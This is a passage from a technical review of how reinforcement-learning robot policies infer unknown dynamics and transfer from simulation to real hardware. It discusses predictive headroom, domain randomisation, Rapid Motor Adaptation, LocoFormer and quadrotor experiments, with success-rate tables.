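Smirnov and colleagues (October 2026) use predictive headroom to measure how much a context encoder could still add to a one-step prediction. Let P_c be the dynamics in context c, and let P̄ be the best prediction without knowing c, which averages the P_c with each context weighted by its probability given the current state and action. Then

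headroom = E[KL(P_c(·|s,a) ‖ P̄(·|s,a))] = I(c; s' | s, a).

The KL term is the extra prediction loss from using P̄ when P_c is true. With two equally likely contexts, headroom is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For the noisy motor, a push of 0.5 has a headroom of 0.34 if both signs are equally likely. If the point's position already makes one sign 99 per cent likely, headroom is at most 0.06.

The experiments used an agent that acted at random for 5,000 episodes in each setting. In the windy grid, the designed difference between winds averaged 0.871, but headroom was only 0.077. Smirnov and colleagues found that weighting positions and actions by how often they occurred lowered the value to 0.620, so part of the designed variation lay where the agent seldom went. The rest of the drop came from weighting each wind by its probability given the agent's position.

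If the agent's position carries the evidence, moving the agent should erase it. In separate data without resets, headroom was 0.078. Resetting the agent to a random position and direction every ten steps raised headroom to 0.411, and resetting it every two steps raised headroom to 0.723, although the wind stayed the same throughout each episode. The resets also spread the agent more evenly over the grid, so erased evidence doesn't explain the whole rise.

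In a second grid, "resistance" made each action fail with a hidden probability between 0 and 0.9. The three corresponding values were 0.062, 0.059 and 0.055. The agent's position gave almost no information about this probability, and headroom was low because the dynamics barely differed over a single step. Knowing the failure rate only shifts the odds between moving and staying put, which is worth about 0.15 for an action that can change the state, and four of the seven actions do nothing in an empty grid. Frequent resets would therefore not make this a good test of context inference, and the designer would need to vary something else.

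Smirnov and colleagues tested only synthetic worlds whose exact dynamics they knew, and they did not train policies or compare returns. Anyone who wants the headroom for a trained policy has to measure it on that policy's own data. Small one-step differences may also add up when an agent plans many steps ahead.

High headroom doesn't guarantee a higher return either. In the noise-free motor example, the first push has a headroom of 0.69, the maximum for two contexts, whether the unknown is the motor's sign or whether its strength is 0.8 or 1.2. But in a single move, not knowing the strength lowers the agent's return by about 0.04, while not knowing the sign lowers it by 1. A benchmark for context inference should therefore report both headroom, which limits how much inference can improve prediction, and the optimality gap, which limits how much it can improve return.

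## Do the gains carry over to real robots?

Smirnov and colleagues could compute headroom because they knew the exact dynamics of their synthetic worlds. Nobody knows a real robot's dynamics exactly, so a policy that moves from a simulator to hardware always meets a dynamics shift, even on the robot that the simulator was meant to copy.

### Why the simulator and the robot differ

Part of the difference comes from inaccurate physical parameters in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) points out that mass, friction and inertia are hard to measure and can change over time. The rest comes from physics that the simulator leaves out. Most simulators treat a robot's links as rigid and assume its motors produce the commanded torque at once. Real links bend, gears have play, motors lag, and a draining battery lowers the torque. Motor firmware also often filters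 the commands, and manufacturers usually restrict access to that firmware.

Physics missing from the simulator is harder to deal with than wrong parameter values, because no setting of the simulator reproduces the robot. Suppose a real motor has the normal sign but carries out every command one step late, while the simulator has no delay and varies only the sign c. If the agent alternates between pushes of 0.5 and −0.5, each movement is the opposite of the latest command, as if c were −1. If it always pushes the same way, the movements fit c = +1. An encoder trained in this simulator can therefore output either sign, depending on how the agent moves, and neither sign accounts for the delay.

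A policy can still work on a real robot when the simulator's dynamics don't exactly match the robot's. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the gap in dynamics from the gap in performance, and an engineer only has to close the performance gap.

### Pushing a puck with randomised physics

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a target on a table, then ran the policy on a real arm with no further training. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the damping of each joint, the puck's friction and the time between actions. The main policy had a recurrent memory from which it could infer the physics. The critic, which only training requires, received the true parameters. The table gives success rates:

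| Policy | Simulator | Real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised physics, recurrent memory | 0.91 | 0.89 | 28 |
| Randomised physics, last 8 states and actions | 0.87 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Randomised physics, no memory | 0.83 | 0.67 | 12 |
| Fixed physics, no memory | 0.51 | 0 | 10 |

Randomisation improved success on the real arm more than recurrent memory did. Without memory, randomisation raised the success rate from zero to two thirds. Adding memory raised it by another 22 percentage points, but with so few trials the standard error of that difference is about 15 points.

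Success also depended on what the researchers randomised. When they trained the recurrent policy with a fixed time between actions, its success rate on the real arm fell from 0.89 to 0.29. Leaving out sensor noise lowered it to 0.25, while fixing the masses of the links lowered it only to 0.64. Delay and noise mattered most, though they are easy to forget when listing physical parameters. The policy trained with all the randomisation still achieved a success rate of 0.91 when the researchers stuck a packet of crisps under the puck, which changed how it slid.

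Randomisation doesn't always determine whether a policy transfers to a real robot. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, transferred to hardware at several gaits and speeds without randomisation. With some other design choices, policies failed to transfer even with randomisation.

### The hand that solved a Rubik's cube

OpenAI combined randomisation and memory on a larger scale in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Its method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of each parameter as the policy improves.

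The cleanest test used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target orientations. Two policies trained for the same time with the same settings, one with randomisation ranges picked by hand and the other with ranges set automatically. They averaged 42.5 and 40.5 targets respectively in simulation, and 2.7 and 13.3 on the real hand over 10 trials each. A third policy, trained for longer, at a larger scale and on still wider ranges, averaged 32.0 on the real hand, but it also had more data, so the gain can't be attributed to wider randomisation alone.

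The same pattern appeared on the cube itself. A full scramble took 43 moves, and the best policy completed 26.8 of them on average. It completed at least half the scramble in six of 10 trials and all of it in two. Those trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angles of its faces. When the policy had to get the angles from cameras instead, the average fell to 12.8 moves and it never completed the full scramble.

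The researchers also tested in simulation, but not on the real robot, whether the policy's memory encoded the dynamics. They let the hand flip the cube 10 times, erased the memory and let it continue. The next flip took longer, and later flips sped up again, as one would expect if the memory held useful information about the physics. When they kept the memory and changed the physics instead, the hand failed more often than after the erasure. They suggest that the policy was still acting as if the old physics applied. However, trials that survive 10 flips tend to have easy physics, and the change replaced it with average physics, which may explain some of the additional failures.

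Another test disabled a random joint. Failures rose sharply and then declined, but the policy never quite matched one trained with the joint disabled from the start.

Finally, they trained a small network to predict the cube's physical properties from the memory. After a few seconds of play, it correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80 per cent of the time, but it did little better than chance on the cube's mass. Size probably matters more for turning the faces. For the block task, accuracy on size rose from 68 per cent with the narrowest randomisation to 83 per cent with a much wider one. Because inference improved as randomisation widened, the trials on the real hand can't separate their effects.

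### Rapid Motor Adaptation, step by step

Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, trains the inference directly. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed it for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12 kilograms and has 12 motors. It sees no images and must feel its way from its joints, its tilt and its foot contacts. The method has three steps:

1. In simulation, an encoder compresses 17 true parameters into a code z of eight numbers. The parameters are the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the ground. A policy receives z along with the robot's state and its last action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to hold whatever helps the robot walk.
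2. The researchers freeze the policy and train a second network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the estimate.
3. On the robot, the true parameters are unknown, so the encoder is useless. The adaptation module updates ẑ about 10 times a second, and the policy picks actions 100 times a second using the latest estimate.

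Like Yu and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues train the module on walks guided by its own estimates, so it also learns from stumbles. Researchers call this kind of design teacher–student training. The teacher receives information available only in simulation, and the student learns to act without it.

Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with other methods in simulation, using ranges slightly wider than in training. Each figure covers three trained policies and 1,000 episodes per policy:

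| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy with the true code | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Randomised policy trained without a code | 62.4% |
| Explicit estimates of the 17 parameters | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module off | 52.1% |
| Code tuned on trial runs in the new setting | 41.7% |

The learned controllers had the same architecture and reward, so the 11-point lead over the randomised policy is good evidence that inference itself helps. That lead is about 80 per cent of the gap between the randomised policy and the policy given the true code.

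### Why the code need not match the physics

Explicitly estimating the environment's parameters worked less well than doing no inference. Kumar and colleagues argue that several parameters can have the same effect on the robot's motion, and that the policy only needs a code that leads to the right action.

Suppose a motor's force is its strength multiplied by the battery level. A strength of 1 with a level of 0.5 and a strength of 0.5 with a level of 1 both give half the full force, so the two cases can't be distinguished from any record of movements. If they are equally common, an estimator trained on squared error outputs 0.75 for both quantities, which implies a force of 0.56. A code that stores only the product gives the exact force, although it contains neither the strength nor the battery level.

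The code can also leave out whatever doesn't affect the choice of action. When the real A1 stepped onto an oily plastic sheet, two of the code's eight numbers shifted as the robot began to slip and stayed shifted as it kept walking. The shift reflected the change in the ground, but neither number was a measurement of friction.

### What the trials on the real A1 compared

Outdoors, the robot running RMA walked over sand, mud and tall vegetation without a failure. It got down the steps of a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials and crossed piles of cement and pebbles in 80 per cent. The simulator had contained no stairs, plants or sinking ground. Indoors, the robot crossed the oily sheet in 90 per cent of runs. In other indoor tests, with five trials each, it stepped down 15 centimetres 80 per cent of the time and always crossed a foam mattress. It also carried up to 12 kilograms with a high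 success rate, although it had trained with loads of no more than 6. Four successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 per cent, so the variety of tests is more persuasive than any single figure.

To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA with only two other controllers on it, the manufacturer's own and RMA with its adaptation module off. The manufacturer's controller failed on uneven foam. With the module off, the robot rarely fell under heavy loads, but above 8 kilograms it stopped moving forward.

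This comparison probably overstates how much inference adds to randomisation, because switching the module off removes an input the policy was trained to rely on. In simulation, RMA beat this version by 21 points but beat the policy trained without a code, which is a fairer comparison, by only 11. Nobody tested that policy, or the one with explicit estimates, on the real A1.

### A locked leg and a heavier load

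Researchers still use this approach. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (2026) freezes a policy and trains a history encoder on data from the student's own walking, as RMA does. *Beyond Domain Randomization* trains the teacher and student at the same time with a shared action network, and pulls the student's encoding towards the teacher's.

The most informative recent hardware figures come from Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They restricted the joints of one front leg on a Go2, a four-legged robot of 15.7 kilograms, or loaded batteries onto its back. Their adaptation module estimates the joint limits and the added mass from the last 0.4 seconds. The control was the same policy with a fixed description of an undamaged, unloaded Go2. Each success rate comes from 10 trials:

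| Change to the robot | Fixed description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| Leg joints limited to 30% of their range | 20% | 80% |
| Leg joints limited to 10% | 0% | 30% |
| 2.5 kg payload | 30% | 70% |
| 5 kg payload | 0% | 50% |

Altogether, the robot succeeded in 23 of 40 trials with estimation and in five of 40 without it. Both versions used the same weights, so extra randomisation or data can't explain the difference. However, the control again received wrong information, and a policy trained without a description might have done better. All four changes also lay within the range of the training simulations. Even with estimation, seven of 10 trials failed when the leg was almost locked.

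In simulation, policies using explicit estimates or a learned code both came close to the performance of one that knew the robot's true body. The estimator had an easier task here than in Kumar and colleagues' work, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Their estimator had to recover 17 quantities, including the strength of each motor, while joint limits and added mass are fewer kinds of unknown and affect the motion more clearly.

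### Long memories and unfamiliar bodies

Kumar and colleagues (2021) also tried a single policy that read the recent history directly, but it walked unnaturally and performed poorly. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) showed that a single policy with a much longer memory could do far more. They trained a transformer on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. Its memory reaches back up to 18 seconds and is kept after a fall, so the policy can use one attempt to guide the next, as in RL².

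LocoFormer was tested in simulation on 10 commercial and research robots it had never controlled. Each robot was scored from 0 to 1 on how far it got towards a goal. LocoFormer averaged 0.96, and policies trained on each robot averaged 0.99. A recurrent network trained in the same way as LocoFormer averaged 0.37, so training on a wide range of robots wasn't enough without a suitable memory. A transformer that received the robot's measurements but remembered only 64 steps averaged 0.78. Nearly half of its deficit came from one robot, a biped without ankles, on which it scored 0.07.

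That biped also gives the clearest sign of inference. Five seconds of practice before the test raised LocoFormer's score on it from 0.87 to 0.96, with no change to the policy's weights. Across all 10 robots the gain was just 0.02, because the policy usually adapted well enough during the test.

Liu and colleagues locked a knee of a physical Go2 robot as it walked. The robot tipped forward, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it began moving forward with large swings of the thigh. A wheeled robot switched to walking when its wheels locked and back to rolling when they were released. None of these faults was part of training. But the researchers report no trial counts or success rates for these tests, so the results show that such adaptation is possible but not how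 often it works. Training took about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot.

A description of the robot's body, when available, can replace some of this inference. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained a policy on 817 simulated bodies and then used it to walk a real Go2 and a real humanoid that were not in the training set. The policy got each robot's structure from its design file, which would not show damage such as a broken knee.

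### Too fast, or outside the family

An estimator needs data from after a change, and an unstable robot may fall before the estimator has enough. A real robot controlled by LocoFormer fell on its first attempt to balance on two legs without ankle motors, and walked steadily only on the third. Li and colleagues' module needs about 0.4 seconds to settle after a sudden change, during which the policy acts on partly outdated estimates. A window of about one second gave more accurate estimates, but they chose a shorter one for efficiency.

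Quick changes in dynamics do not always cause failure. In the simulated tests of RMA, the physics changed about once a second on average, so the half-second window included a change roughly 40 per cent of the time. RMA still came within three points of the policy that was given the true code. However, the changes stayed close to the training range, and a walking robot can often take a few poor steps without falling.

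Real robots can also encounter physics that the simulator never produced. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) trained 1,000 policies, each for its own simulated quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent network with only 2,084 weights to imitate them all. That network flew 10 real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one of them, it followed a fast figure of eight with an error of 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained for that drone alone. The researchers could also accurately estimate a simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the network's memory (R² of 0.95), although the network had not been trained to predict it.

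Some of the real drones bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. They think the network infers a drone's thrust from changes in velocity, so a late reading causes errors in that inference as well as in the control, much like the motor delay described above. They conclude that structural differences between simulation and reality, such as this delay, hurt more than inaccurate parameters.

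The policy also performed worse outside the parameter range it was trained on. Training covered thrust-to-weight ratios up to 5. On a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12, the policy stayed stable but flew at the wrong height. Capping that drone's ratio at 5 restored excellent tracking.

### Humanoids that manage without inference

Many recent robots rely on randomisation, either alone or with faster training. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran a plain feedforward network on a real humanoid after training it with random motor strengths and other variations. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained two humanoids to walk under random masses, friction, delays and pushes. Without inferring the context, its faster algorithms coped with strong pushes in training that PPO could not handle.

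When a transfer fails, researchers often start by varying the simulation more. The robots in *HuMBLE* (2026) learned to keep their ankles stiff, which caused no trouble in simulation but made them stumble on real ground. The researchers then added random bumps to the simulated floor halfway through the teacher's training, late enough to preserve its style of movement. *FADA* (2026) instead updates part of the controller with data from the real robot, so it doesn't rely on memory alone to adapt.

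Robots that handle objects use similar methods. *ADEPT* (2026) trains its teacher and student with objects of half to three times their normal mass, and widens the ranges as the success rate rises, as OpenAI did for its robot hand. In *AdaptManip* (2026), a humanoid lifts boxes using a recurrent network that estimates where the box is. The network mainly infers the state, so a benefit from it wouldn't show that the robot had inferred the box's weight.

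### Has anyone tested an invariance penalty on hardware?

No one appears to have tested a penalty like those of IRM or risk extrapolation on a real robot under changed dynamics. Sonar and colleagues ran the most similar test, a door-opening task, in simulation. Aljalbout and colleagues cover losses that make features similar in simulation and reality, including the method of Yoneda and colleagues, but list them as remedies for differences in perception, not dynamics.

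Peng and colleagues describe what may be the nearest hardware precedent, work by Daftry and colleagues on drones that steer using a single camera. Daftry and colleagues trained a network to produce similar features for matching examples from different domains, and used it to transfer a policy between environments and between drone models. The drones presumably handled differently, but the method aligned visual features and needed data from the new domain.

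A direct test would not need new equipment. Researchers could train a recurrent policy with and without the penalty in a simulator like that of Peng and colleagues, giving the pucks colours that usually indicate their friction, and then reverse the pairing on the real table. Comparing the two versions would show whether the penalty stops the policy from relying on colour while still letting it use its memory to infer friction.
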